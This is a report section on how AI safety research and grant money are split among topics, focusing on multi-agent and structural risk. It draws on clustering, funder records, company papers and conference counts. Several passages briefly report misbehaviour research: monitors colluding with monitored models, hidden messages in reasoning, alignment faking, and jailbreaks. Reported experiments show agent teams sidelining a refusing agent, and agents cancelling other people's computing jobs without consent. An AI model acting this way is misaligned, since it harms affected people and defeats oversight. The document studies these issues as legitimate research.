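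Counts of posts also give great weight to a few prolific writers. Stuart Armstrong, who worked mainly on foundations and values, wrote or co-wrote at least 239 of the grouped articles. That is 7.5%, about the same as the share of multi-agent work in the 2021 donor review. One person who often posts short pieces can therefore affect the shares as much as an entire subfield.

### Why five groups can hide a small topic

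The absence of a multi-agent group looks like evidence of neglect, but k-means with five centres would probably miss the topic even if it were fairly healthy. The method tries to make the total squared distance between articles and their centres as small as possible. Dividing a group into two parts, with *m* and *n* articles, reduces that total by

reduction = (*m* × *n*) / (*m* + *n*) × *d*²

where *d* is the distance between the centres of the two parts. Suppose a group of 600 articles contains 60 on multi-agent risk. Separating them gives a reduction of 54*d*², whereas dividing another group of 600 into equal halves the same distance apart gives 150*d*². With only five centres available, the algorithm would prefer the equal halves unless the multi-agent articles were about 1.7 times as far from their neighbours as the halves were from each other.

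Multi-agent articles may not be worded alike, so an algorithm that sorts by wording could easily spread them across the agent alignment, foundations and governance groups. They similarly fell into both subject areas of Riedel and Deibel's database.

If multi-agent work made up 6% or 7% of the 3,201 articles, as it did of the donor review, there would be about 200 such articles, roughly half the size of the governance group. Five groups could easily not include a separate one for a topic that small, and they would look the same if there were only 20 such articles. But the result makes it unlikely that multi-agent risk was one of the field's main subjects by 2022, since several hundred articles with a common vocabulary would probably have formed a group. A closer estimate requires labeling each article, which later studies of conference papers have done with language models.

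## Grant records

Grants show what funders paid for, often a year or more before the work appears in papers or posts. A public grant record usually gives the recipient, the amount, the date and perhaps a sentence on the purpose. It rarely specifies a threat model, so readers have to infer one from a title or an abstract.

Grant databases generally record the amount a funder awards to a project and date all of it to the announcement. The award may be part of a larger sum that a donor pledged, and the grantee may spend it over several years.

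### The 2015 competition

The Future of Life Institute, then an all-volunteer non-profit in Boston, held the field's first formal grant competition in 2015. Elon Musk had pledged $10 million for a research programme, and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, added $1,186,000 to the first round. This was a lot for the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* put the budgets of two of the main existing groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, at about $1 million a year each.

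According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, 37 researchers received $6.5 million. The table below is a new classification of their projects. It gives each project one label, based on its abstract where possible and otherwise on its title.

| Main subject | Projects | Amount | Share of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction among AI systems | 2 | $400,000 | 6.2% |
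| AI agents that police other agents | 1 | $50,000 | 0.8% |
| Policy, law and economics | 4 | $399,210 | 6.1% |
| Oxford-Cambridge strategy centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 23.1% |
| Everything else | 29 | about $4,150,000 | 63.9% |

The two projects in the top row received $200,000 each. In *Mechanism Design for AI Architectures*, David Parkes of Harvard imagined a future with a massive number of AIs, owned by many firms, individuals and governments. He proposed to use mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that lead self-interested participants to good results. In *Understanding and Mitigating AI Threats to the Financial System*, Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan planned to simulate markets full of trading algorithms, search for weaknesses and study how a pricing anomaly could spread into a wider panic. A safety funder was already paying for research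 on such events five years before Critch and Krueger used the flash crash of 2010 as a warning about multi-agent risk.

The smaller grant went to Adrian Weller of Cambridge for an *Investigation of Self-Policing AI Agents*, in which some agents would watch others and report bad behaviour. The method involves several systems, but the threat it addresses is mostly misalignment, as with debate between models. Counting it as multi-agent raises the share from 6.2% to 6.9%, close to the 6% or 7% found in the 2021 donor review.

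Some grants for other subjects also paid for multi-agent work. One of the three main aims of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's alignment project was to help agents cooperate in multi-agent settings. The Future of Life Institute's list of the programme's results includes a 2016 paper by Critch on cooperation between agents and a one-day workshop on multi-agent dilemmas. The table excludes this work because the project's main subject was alignment.

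Almost none of the grants address misuse. The closest is Heather Roff's project on autonomous weapons, for which she received $136,918, or 2.1% of the total. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Heather Roff*, says it covers human control over such weapons and how they will change conflict, so it could equally count as structural. The table lists it under policy. Another project, in Melbourne, tested how well learning systems withstand manipulation, but this concerns attacks on AI, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

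The other three policy grants are small. Peter Asaro received $116,974 for *Regulating Autonomous Artificial Agents*, a study of who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm. Michael Webb received $76,318 for *Optimal Transition to the AI Economy*, on how to tax and redistribute income as automation spreads. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists $69,000 for a one-day summit on AI and work. Only the last two clearly concern how AI changes the economy, and together they make up 2.2% of the money.

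Roughly 20 of the 37 projects were technical work on single systems, such as learning human preferences, proving that software behaves as specified, or detecting unfamiliar situations. The rest of the "everything else" row was mostly forecasting, ethics and training for young researchers.

The call for proposals partly explains this. Its headline topics in computer science were verification, validity, security and control, none of which is specifically about interaction among AI systems. The multi-agent projects therefore probably came about more because of the applicants than the funder. Open Philanthropy listed transparency, robustness, forecasting and learning what humans value among the directions it found especially promising, though with low confidence. It attributed the risks from AI to "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents", a division that Zwetsloot and Dafoe later criticised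 for leaving out structural risks.

The small multi-agent share may be due to a lack of proposals rather than the funders' choices. Nearly 300 teams applied, but Open Philanthropy could not publish the rejected proposals, so outsiders can't tell how many concerned multi-agent risk. If only a handful did, researchers had neglected the topic before the review, but if dozens did, the reviewers chose to fund other work.

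### How one centre changes the result

The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a new research centre run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge. The grant's abstract describes policy work, in which the centre would develop measures for governments and industry leaders and study the strategic effects of very powerful AI. However, the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the grant as funding for "policy and technical research".

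The centre's activities fit Oxford's description better. One of its workshops covered international governance and surveillance. Another covered geopolitical strategy and whether countries could build AGI together, as they built the International Space Station. It also covered many technical questions about controlling AI. The programme's publications include an Oxford report on the strategic effects of openness in AI development, which is structural work, and a paper co-written by an Oxford researcher on agents that people can safely interrupt, which is single-system work.

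Here is what happens to the shares under four ways of treating the $1.5 million.

| Treatment of the centre | Policy, law and economics | Interaction among AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| All policy | 29.2% | 6.2% |
| Half policy, half technical | 17.7% | 6.2% |
| No topic, but kept in the total | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Left out of the total | 8.0% | 8.0% |

The policy share varies almost fivefold for the same set of grants. The half-and-half split is a guess, but it is probably more accurate than either extreme. Excluding the centre from the total changes even the multi-agent share, though nobody suggests that the centre worked mainly on multi-agent risk.

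Accurately dividing any grant that supports a whole organisation among research topics would require knowing how its staff spent their time, which grant databases don't record. The problem is worse for structural research than for multi-agent research, because policy institutes and strategy centres often do the structural work and rarely focus on only one threat.

### The same money, a larger share

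The $6.5 million covered several years of work. Musk's contribution to the round was capped at $6 million, which the institute had to pay out at $2 million a year for three years. Individual projects ran for one, two or three years. For example, the forecasting project AI Impacts won $49,310 in July 2015, and Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the grant would pay for a year of work starting that September. A chart that dates every award to 2015 would therefore show a burst of activity that year and almost none in the next two.

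In 2018, the institute spent $2 million of Musk's remaining money on a round of grants. Conn (2018) lists ten grants in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*. Three have titles about multi-agent topics: learning the aims of several agents at once ($100,000), teamwork without prior coordination ($200,000) and fair cooperation ($150,000). Together they received $450,000, or 22.5% of the round.

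The share has more than tripled since 2015, mainly because the total fell by more than two-thirds. The amount hardly changed, going from $400,000 or $450,000 to $450,000. The 22.5% figure is also generous because it is based on titles. It includes a $100,000 project that pairs multi-agent learning with value alignment, and without that project the share is 17.5%. With only ten grants, reclassifying one can change the share considerably.

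Structural work also did better in 2018. The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to study what would make competitors in an AI race keep to a safety agreement, which is among the clearest cases of structural research in these records. The Governance of AI Programme received $276,000. Its leader, Allan Dafoe, co-wrote the article on the structural perspective in 2019. The two grants make up 25% of the round, but the second raises the same problem as the Oxford-Cambridge centre, because a governance programme can study almost any AI policy question.

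### Open Philanthropy's database

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, became by far the largest funder of AI safety. Some of its early grants supported work that critics of the field's priorities might have wanted. In June 2016 it recommended $277,435 over three years for *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios*. The money was for the economist Robin Hanson to study a multipolar scenario, in which no one actor dominates. Anyone classifying grants by title would probably count this one as forecasting.

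Later that year, *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) recorded a $199,000 grant for preliminary work on policy questions. Open Philanthropy also gave $120,000 for a *Stanford University AI Economic Impacts Workshop* and $16,587 for a retreat where economics students would draw up a research agenda on mechanism design for AI safety. It filed the retreat grant under building a community of people concerned with global catastrophes, so a search of only its AI grants would miss it.

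These four grants total $613,022. A single entry in the Open Philanthropy list, "SeedAI — General Support", is for $1,610,178, more than two and a half times as much, but its title does not mention a research topic. Classifying it by what the organisation does would make the count depend on a judgement about the organisation rather than on the grant record.

Support for individuals is similarly hard to classify. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* describes about $2,325,000 over five years for eight doctoral researchers in machine learning. The researchers could change subject and keep the funding, so classifying it by their 2019 work would assume that they didn't change.

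Adding up the grants in this database that name multi-agent research would therefore give a firm lower limit on its funding, but the upper limit would be very uncertain. The claim that the subject is neglected is easier to defend with the lower limit, though using it means assuming that general grants paid for no multi-agent work.

### Two smaller funds

The Long-Term Future Fund makes many small grants, often to individuals, and its public reports usually explain what each is for, which makes the grants easier to classify. But the fund supports more than AI safety. The fund's *November 2020* report includes $3,579 for research on how long institutions have lasted, to help judge whether a charitable foundation could survive for centuries. Anyone calculating a share of AI safety funding has to exclude such grants first.

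The classification of one grant depends on which evidence is used. In *May 2021*, the fund offered up to $200,000 for doctoral students and computing at a new laboratory run by David Krueger, Critch's co-author on the research agenda that made the neglect claim. Because of that co-authorship, the grant might be counted as support for multi-agent work. The ARM Fund's *Grants*, a later list from the same grantmaking team, describes the laboratory as a deep learning and alignment group, which suggests counting the grant under misalignment. The list categorizes the grant as "Building research capacity", which suggests neither topic.

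The record is also incomplete. A commenter on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) referred to 52 grantees who did not want their grants publicised. There is no particular reason to think these grantees worked on multi-agent risk. But policy work can be sensitive, so confidential grants might include more structural than technical research.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money largely from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, supports causes besides AI. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives estimates for the three funders in 2024.

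| Funder | AI safety grants, 2024 | All grants, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6 million | not given |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2 million | $19.86 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million | $5.4 million |

About a third of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money and a quarter of the Long-Term Future Fund's went to causes other than AI safety. Open Philanthropy provided 79% of the $80.8 million that the three funders gave to AI safety. Measuring the field's priorities by dollars therefore mostly measures that foundation's priorities. Moving a tenth of its AI grants from one category to another would shift more money than the Long-Term Future Fund gave to AI safety all year. The smaller funds may be a better guide to what individual researchers wanted to do, because they make many grants to people who propose their own projects.

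### Money set aside for cooperation and systemic risk

The Cooperative AI Foundation is the clearest case of dedicated multi-agent funding. It started in 2021 with an endowment of $15 million, more than twice the whole 2015 competition. This money is available for future grants. If the foundation spent it evenly over ten years, it would spend $1.5 million a year, about 2% of what the three funders above gave to AI safety in 2024. Counted in a single year, the full $15 million would equal 19% of their total.

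The grants are fairly modest. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists $140,000 in 2024 for Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes, who had also won one of the two multi-agent grants in 2015. They are studying ways to promote cooperation among agents, especially when one party commits to a strategy and the others respond. Another project uses large simulated groups to study when learning agents start cooperating without their designer intending it.

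Grants like these are easier to classify as multi-agent work than as safety work. The simulated groups play public-goods games, which researchers also use to study real cooperation problems such as limiting climate change. Riedel and Deibel might therefore have excluded the project as work that would have happened anyway.

Government funding for the subject has also begun. The UK AI Security Institute's systemic safety grants list "Understanding how AI agents interact" as a theme that includes research on how agents behave in game environments. "Systemic" is broader than "structural" here, since other themes include reliability in healthcare and finance, the security of AI infrastructure, and personal privacy. An AI system that gives bad advice in a hospital can do widespread harm without changing anyone's incentives. Counting the entire programme as structural would therefore exaggerate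 the amount of structural research.

The same institute runs a separate alignment programme. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it announced the first 60 grants and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. That is the size of the fund, so dividing it by 60 would not give the average grant. The programme's title does not show how many of the projects involve several AI systems.

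Structural research by economists can be even harder to find. In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a record of a $109,564 grant to support Anton Korinek's research on the economics of transformative AI. The record is titled *University of Virginia* (2025), and much of its short description is about Thomas Jefferson founding the university. A program that classified grants by title would not identify this one as AI research.

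### The $40 million call of 2025

Calls for proposals avoid some of these problems, because a funder states what it wants before anyone applies. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend roughly $40 million on technical research over five months in 2025, and more if the applications were good enough. The forum announcement, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, lists 21 research areas in five groups.

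None of the 21 areas is devoted to risks from interaction among AI systems. The closest is "Encoded reasoning in CoT and inter-model communication". CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The area covers the concern that models could hide information from human readers in this reasoning or in messages to one another. Work on this could help research on collusion. But the area is in a group on sophisticated misbehaviour by language models, alongside experiments on models that only pretend to be aligned, and it mainly concerns whether people can oversee a model.

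The call covers misuse slightly better. Research on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and on removing knowledge from a model can make deliberate harm more difficult. Both kinds of research can also serve other purposes, and the call groups jailbreaks with unintentional misalignment in a single area.

Open Philanthropy's list of research areas is better evidence of neglect than most of the grant titles, because the funder was choosing among technical subjects and could include many of them. But the list shows only what Open Philanthropy asked for. Applicants could propose multi-agent experiments within several of the areas, and the $40 million was an expected budget, so the amount awarded may differ.

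Open Philanthropy also ran a separate call for governance research, so the technical call alone is not a fair measure of its interest in structural risk. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI Governance and Policy RFP* lists six subject areas, including international governance, company policy, law and strategic analysis. Research on incentives to race would fit there. Multi-agent researchers had a less obvious place to apply, because experiments on groups of AI systems are technical work but were not among the technical call's areas.

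### Money outside the records

Grants can appear twice when one funder gives to another. Open Philanthropy's records list its $1,186,000 for the 2015 competition as a single entry without topics, while the Future of Life Institute's records list the projects the money funded, with their topics. Adding the two would count the same money twice. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, there may be similar overlaps among current funders, but they should make little difference to the digest's overall totals. They could matter more for a small topic, where one repeated grant may be a large part of the total.

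Pledges are an even less reliable guide to spending. A forecast for 2024 that accompanies *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* includes $30 million from the Future of Life Institute. This figure was based on a cryptocurrency donation, worth $600 million on paper, that might fetch $300 million, which the institute could spend over ten years. According to a note below the forecast, the institute was unlikely to give away anything close to $30 million that year.

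Company budgets are largely missing from grant records, because no grant database covers the salaries and computing that a company's safety team uses. The same forecast included $30 million for AI companies in its total of $189 million, but gave no basis for the $30 million. If most of the companies' safety spending goes to making their own models behave well, grant records understate the share of the field's spending that goes to work on single systems.

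Universities and public research agencies are missing for a different reason. A public agency that pays an economist to study pricing algorithms, or a computer scientist to study teams of robots, usually has no reason to call the work AI safety. The forecast included $5 million from the US National Science Foundation but left academia for separate consideration. Including that money would probably raise the multi-agent total, but nobody can tell by how much from the safety funders' databases.

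## Papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Grant records leave out the safety research that AI companies fund themselves, but the companies publish some of it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 technical safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and classified none of them under multi-agent safety. That is a lower figure than any from the literature reviews, forums or grant records.

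### How the papers were counted

Delaney and colleagues included a paper if it appeared on one of the companies' websites or if its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. It also had to be relevant to "safe AI development", which they defined as developing systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident. They checked the websites by hand and used a program to search the main preprint server for papers with safety-related words in their titles.

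Each paper was placed in whichever of 11 categories fitted it best. The categories were drawn up before the papers were collected, using earlier research agendas (including Critch and Krueger's) and expert advice.

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
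| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms (building flawed models in order to study them) | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | 0 | 0% |

Misuse has no category of its own. Robustness, safety evaluations and unlearning can help to prevent it, and together they account for 21 papers (26%), but much of that work also concerns accidents or misalignment. Structural risk is missing because Delaney and colleagues limited their study to misuse and accidents, and left out "systemic" research on the settings in which AI operates. Their study therefore can't show whether the companies neglected structural risk.

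### Testing the zero

The first version of the study covered only 61 papers because faulty code had excluded some papers on the preprint server. Delaney and colleagues corrected this in September 2024, making the collection almost a third larger, but multi-agent safety still had no papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, the summary on the website of their think tank, IAPS, still gives the old total and lists three empty categories instead of two.

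Chance is also an unlikely explanation, at least if the companies' true share was anywhere near the 6% or 7% in the 2021 donor review. If a proportion *p* of company safety papers concerned multi-agent risk, and each paper were an independent draw, the chance of finding none among 80 would be

chance of none = (1 − *p*)^80

The chance of finding none would be less than 1% if the true share were 6%, and about 20% if it were 2%. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the companies' share was lower than the donor review's, but the true share could still be zero, 1% or 2%.

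A more serious problem, which Delaney and colleagues acknowledge, is that the rules missed relevant work. DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research and had developed Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation in groups of agents. Delaney and colleagues did not regard DeepMind's general research on multi-agent interaction as specifically about safety, and the rules excluded some of the more relevant papers before they could review them. For example, "Melting Pot 2.0" contains none of their search terms, and other papers had first authors who worked elsewhere.

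They cite four such papers from the period. Adding these would give 4 of 84, or 4.8%, which is not far below the donor review's figure. That estimate is too high, however, because looser rules on authorship and titles would also have added more papers on interpretability, robustness and the other topics.

Whether the four should count depends on how closely research must relate to the systems the companies sell. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that multi-agent learning research has made progress on avoiding miscoordination, conflict and collusion, but that the techniques "have yet to be translated to frontier AI systems". On that view, DeepMind had useful expertise in 2024 that it had not yet applied to its main products.

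Unpublished research is harder to account for. Companies may withhold results that would help competitors, which could include methods for making agents cooperate safely, since these could also make the agents more useful. Some signs of interest would not appear in a count of papers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind both sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, the main dedicated funder of multi-agent work.

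### Why companies might avoid the subject

Delaney and colleagues couldn't see unpublished work, so they also asked what companies stood to gain from each kind of research. They considered reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the resulting products. They left out the values of staff and leaders because it was unclear how these would affect the choice between research topics.

Companies have little reputational or regulatory incentive to research multi-agent safety. When a disaster comes from several companies' agents interacting, responsibility is less clear than when one company's chatbot causes it, so a company has less to lose from ignoring the risk. Regulators find it harder to write rules for such cases. The research may also require rival companies to test their systems together, which could raise antitrust concerns or expose trade secrets.

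But companies do have a commercial reason to work on multi-agent safety, since customers will want agents that can work with other agents. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected the topic to become more relevant to companies, but thought the problem of unclear blame might remain. They named multi-agent safety as one of three areas that could progress slowly without money or effort from governments, charities or universities.

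They were more optimistic about control, the other empty category, and expected companies to take it up if outside researchers showed that it worked. By 2025 control was a major part of Google DeepMind's safety plan, so an empty category in 2024 was not always a sign of lasting neglect.

### A larger count with different boundaries

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. From 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, Strauss and colleagues selected 1,178 on safety and reliability. A paper needed only one author at one of these institutions, so this count should include more joint work than Delaney and colleagues' did. They also reused Delaney and colleagues' collection of Anthropic and OpenAI papers, so the two studies are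 not independent.

They had a language model assign each safety paper to one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- interpretability and transparency
- ethics and bias
- privacy and security
- policy and governance
- post-deployment risks and model traits
- multi-agent and agentic safety

The last category includes research on the safety of single agents, so its total would overstate the amount of multi-agent research. Even with single-agent work included, Strauss and colleagues found research on agent safety "notably absent" from the companies' output, although the companies were developing more and more agents.

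This doesn't settle the argument about DeepMind's older work. A paper from the main database entered the collection only if its title or abstract mentioned language models, transformers or a similar term. It also needed a safety word from a list that included "alignment" and "oversight" but not "cooperation" or "coordination". A paper about simple simulated agents sharing a pasture would probably have failed the first requirement.

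Strauss and colleagues focused mainly on what happens after companies release their products. They searched for papers on eight areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found that these made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. These are shares of all generative AI research, not of safety research. They are also a poor measure of work on structural risk, because a study of how often a model makes factual errors may not concern anyone's incentives. Comparing companies and universities within particular areas is more informative. On misinformation, for example, the companies had 8 papers and the universities 53, a much wider gap than in generative AI research as a whole.

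Strauss and colleagues explain this partly by commercial incentives, since companies have little reason to publicise harm from products they sell. They also blame a concern with existential risk, which they think led researchers to treat the model itself as the source of danger. Critch and Krueger, whose own work was motivated by existential risk, had complained of a similarly narrow focus.

The paper's totals appear to conflict, because it uses two ways of counting and one misleading label. The table below puts them together.

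| | Universities | Companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole papers** | | | |
| Safety and reliability | 795 | 383 | 1,178 |
| Other generative AI | 6,104 | 2,157 | 8,261 |
| All | 6,899 | 2,540 | 9,439 |
| **Adjusted for authorship** | | | |
| Safety and reliability | 438 | 255 | 693 |
| Other generative AI | 3,140 | 1,272 | 4,412 |
| All | 3,578 | 1,527 | 5,105 |

Strauss and colleagues label the "other" rows "All Generative AI", but the figures add up to the stated total of 9,439 only if those rows exclude safety papers. The adjusted figures divide each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counts as half a paper for the company. On this basis, safety made up about 17% of the companies' generative AI research and 12% of the universities', though the companies published very little on agents.

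### Google DeepMind's plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent harm on a scale that would significantly damage humanity. It divides the risks into four areas, mainly according to who, if anyone, means harm. In misuse, the user means harm. In misalignment, the AI system does, and knowingly acts against its developer's intent. A mistake is harm that the system didn't know it would cause. Structural risks arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

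The technical plans cover only misuse and misalignment. Against misuse, the company would test whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If it does, the company would train it to refuse harmful requests, restrict and monitor access, and protect the model from theft. Staff would then try to defeat these measures. Against misalignment, the first line of defence is to train the model well, with AI systems helping people judge work that is too difficult for them to assess alone. The second is control, which treats the model as a possible insider threat by limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

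Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, will usually prevent the severe ones. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, often involving new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create, and some need a political debate about what would count as a solution. They also argue that these risks develop slowly enough that there should in principle be plenty of time to respond. They describe governance as at least as important as the technical work, but the plan has only about one page on structural risks, compared with 14 on misuse and 38 on misalignment.

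This division of labour is reasonable for something like the Production Web, which no single company could stop by improving its own model. Shah and colleagues cite Critch's post among their examples of structural risk, and say that most harms from Critch and Krueger's multi/multi failures would also be structural. But their reasons for setting structural risks aside don't apply well to some multi-agent risks. Two trading systems could set off a crash in minutes, and better technical design might prevent it without any new institution. Because the structural category includes interactions among AI systems as well as among people and organisations, the plan sets aside some problems that a company's engineers could work on.

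Shah and colleagues include some multi-agent methods, such as debate between models, and note that a monitoring model might collude with the model it monitors. In both cases, the threat is still misalignment.

### What the companies have published since mid-2024

Delaney and colleagues' count of zero papers on multi-agent safety is out of date. At least two later papers are clearly about the topic and meet their rule on authorship. Google DeepMind led one and Anthropic led the other.

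Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025) argues that AI with human breadth of ability may first appear as a network of narrower agents, which it calls patchwork AGI. To produce a financial report, one agent might have a second search for market news, a third read company accounts and a fourth do the calculations. The group could then do something that none of its members could do alone. Testing each agent separately might not reveal this, and the network as a whole could become dangerous without anyone noticing.

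Tomašev and colleagues propose having AI agents trade in controlled markets with four layers of protection: the design of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. For example, every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity rose suspiciously fast. Part of the proposal addresses a structural risk. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. The paper suggests safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. It builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which distinguishes agent economies that people design from those that emerge on their own, and isolated economies from those open to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues have not tested whether the four layers would work together.

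Anthropic's *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model across 12 business tasks. Ten were consulting projects based on real enforcement cases. One, for example, involved raising a bank's profits and was based on a lender that had discriminated against borrowers. The teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, which explained part of the gap, but it was still 2.27 points without the refusals. In the teams, when one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and continued the work.

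Two more papers from 2026 have Anthropic co-authors but first authors elsewhere, so they would count only if Anthropic's website linked to them. The first, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), investigated the cause of this gap. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a budget too small to catch nearly every case. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by a single agent. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only about one point. Much of the problem was diffusion of responsibility, in which agents kept to their own part of the job and either didn't test the whole program or ignored the failures they found. Having agents review one another's work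 did not reliably help. The most reliable solution was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

Srinivasan is listed under Harvard on this paper but under Anthropic on Shen and colleagues' paper seven months earlier. The category has so few papers that a change of affiliation like this can noticeably alter the count.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people. In one of its four settings, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, and a single agent acting for everyone achieved 64%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent. This is close to what Hammond and colleagues call conflict, whereas the agents in the other two experiments had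 a common goal.

Delaney and colleagues reviewed 80 papers published over 31 months. At that rate, the companies would have published about 72 more between August 2024 and November 2026. Two multi-agent papers would be just under 3% of those 72, and four would be between 5% and 6%. The true share could be lower, because the companies may now publish more safety research, or higher, because a systematic search might find more than these four papers. None of the four is from OpenAI, so they don't change its count of zero.

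The experiments also fit the analysis of incentives fairly well. Customers already use teams of agents, so making them reliable is commercially useful, and when every agent in a team runs on one company's model, it is clear whose model failed. In June 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced a funding call, worth up to $10 million in total, on interactions among different companies' agents, where blame is hardest to assign. Google DeepMind wrote in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that for the past decade it had "focused on making individual AI models more capable, helpful and safe". According to Technion's notice of the call, *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), *Distributional AGI Safety* was one of three papers that inspired it.

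The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* explains that most groups of agents still work for one person or organisation, but that agents belonging to different owners are beginning to interact online. The funding is for researchers worldwide, so many of the resulting papers will probably have first authors at universities. Delaney and colleagues' rules would not count most of those papers as company research, even though a company helped fund them.

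## Conference and journal papers to 2026

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish only part of the research on AI safety. Many other researchers publish at conferences, the main peer-reviewed outlets in machine learning. Conference papers are useful for testing the neglect claim because organisers publish complete lists of accepted papers, and because people outside the safety community publish there too. But three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted more than 12,000 papers in 2025, so many that recent counts rely on language models to read them.

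### Three conferences over eight years

A public tracker released in 2026 covers all three conferences. Its creators used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 into four classes based on their titles and abstracts: AI safety; ethics and fairness; general capabilities; and truthfulness, reliability and explainability. They also used the model to assign each safety paper one of 17 topics.

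| Year | Papers on safety | Safety's share | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |
| Total | 2,328 | 4.2% | 55,794 |

The number of safety papers grew about 110-fold from 2019 to 2026, but their share of all papers grew only 25-fold. The conferences themselves expanded, which accounts for the difference:

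growth in number = growth in accepted papers × growth in share

The conferences accepted about 4.4 times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, and 4.4 × 25 = 110.

The model labelled 45 of the 2,328 safety papers (1.9%) as multi-agent safety. This percentage mostly describes recent research, because three-quarters of the safety papers are from 2025 and 2026, and only 114 are from before 2023. Even if 7% of those 114 had been about multi-agent risk, that would be eight papers, too few to change the overall percentage much. The 1.9% is therefore weak evidence about the period when Critch and Krueger first made their complaint.

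Even if multi-agent safety had stayed at 1.9% of safety papers, growth in the total would have raised the expected number of multi-agent safety papers from less than one in 2019 to about 19 in 2026.

The tracker has no separate topic for structural risk. The nearest topics are policy and governance, with 26 papers, and strategy and forecasting, with 8. Together they make up 1.5% of the safety papers, and some of those papers probably concern other risks. In the 2021 donor review, policy alone made up 16.5%. Much of that gap must come from the choice of venue, since machine-learning conferences mostly publish algorithms and experiments, and researchers would usually send an argument about treaties or competition law elsewhere.

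Some topics that critics do not call neglected also have low counts at these conferences. The tracker has only three papers on biological risks and nine on control, although control is one of the two main lines of defence in Google DeepMind's plan against misalignment. A low count can therefore mean that researchers publish on a topic elsewhere.

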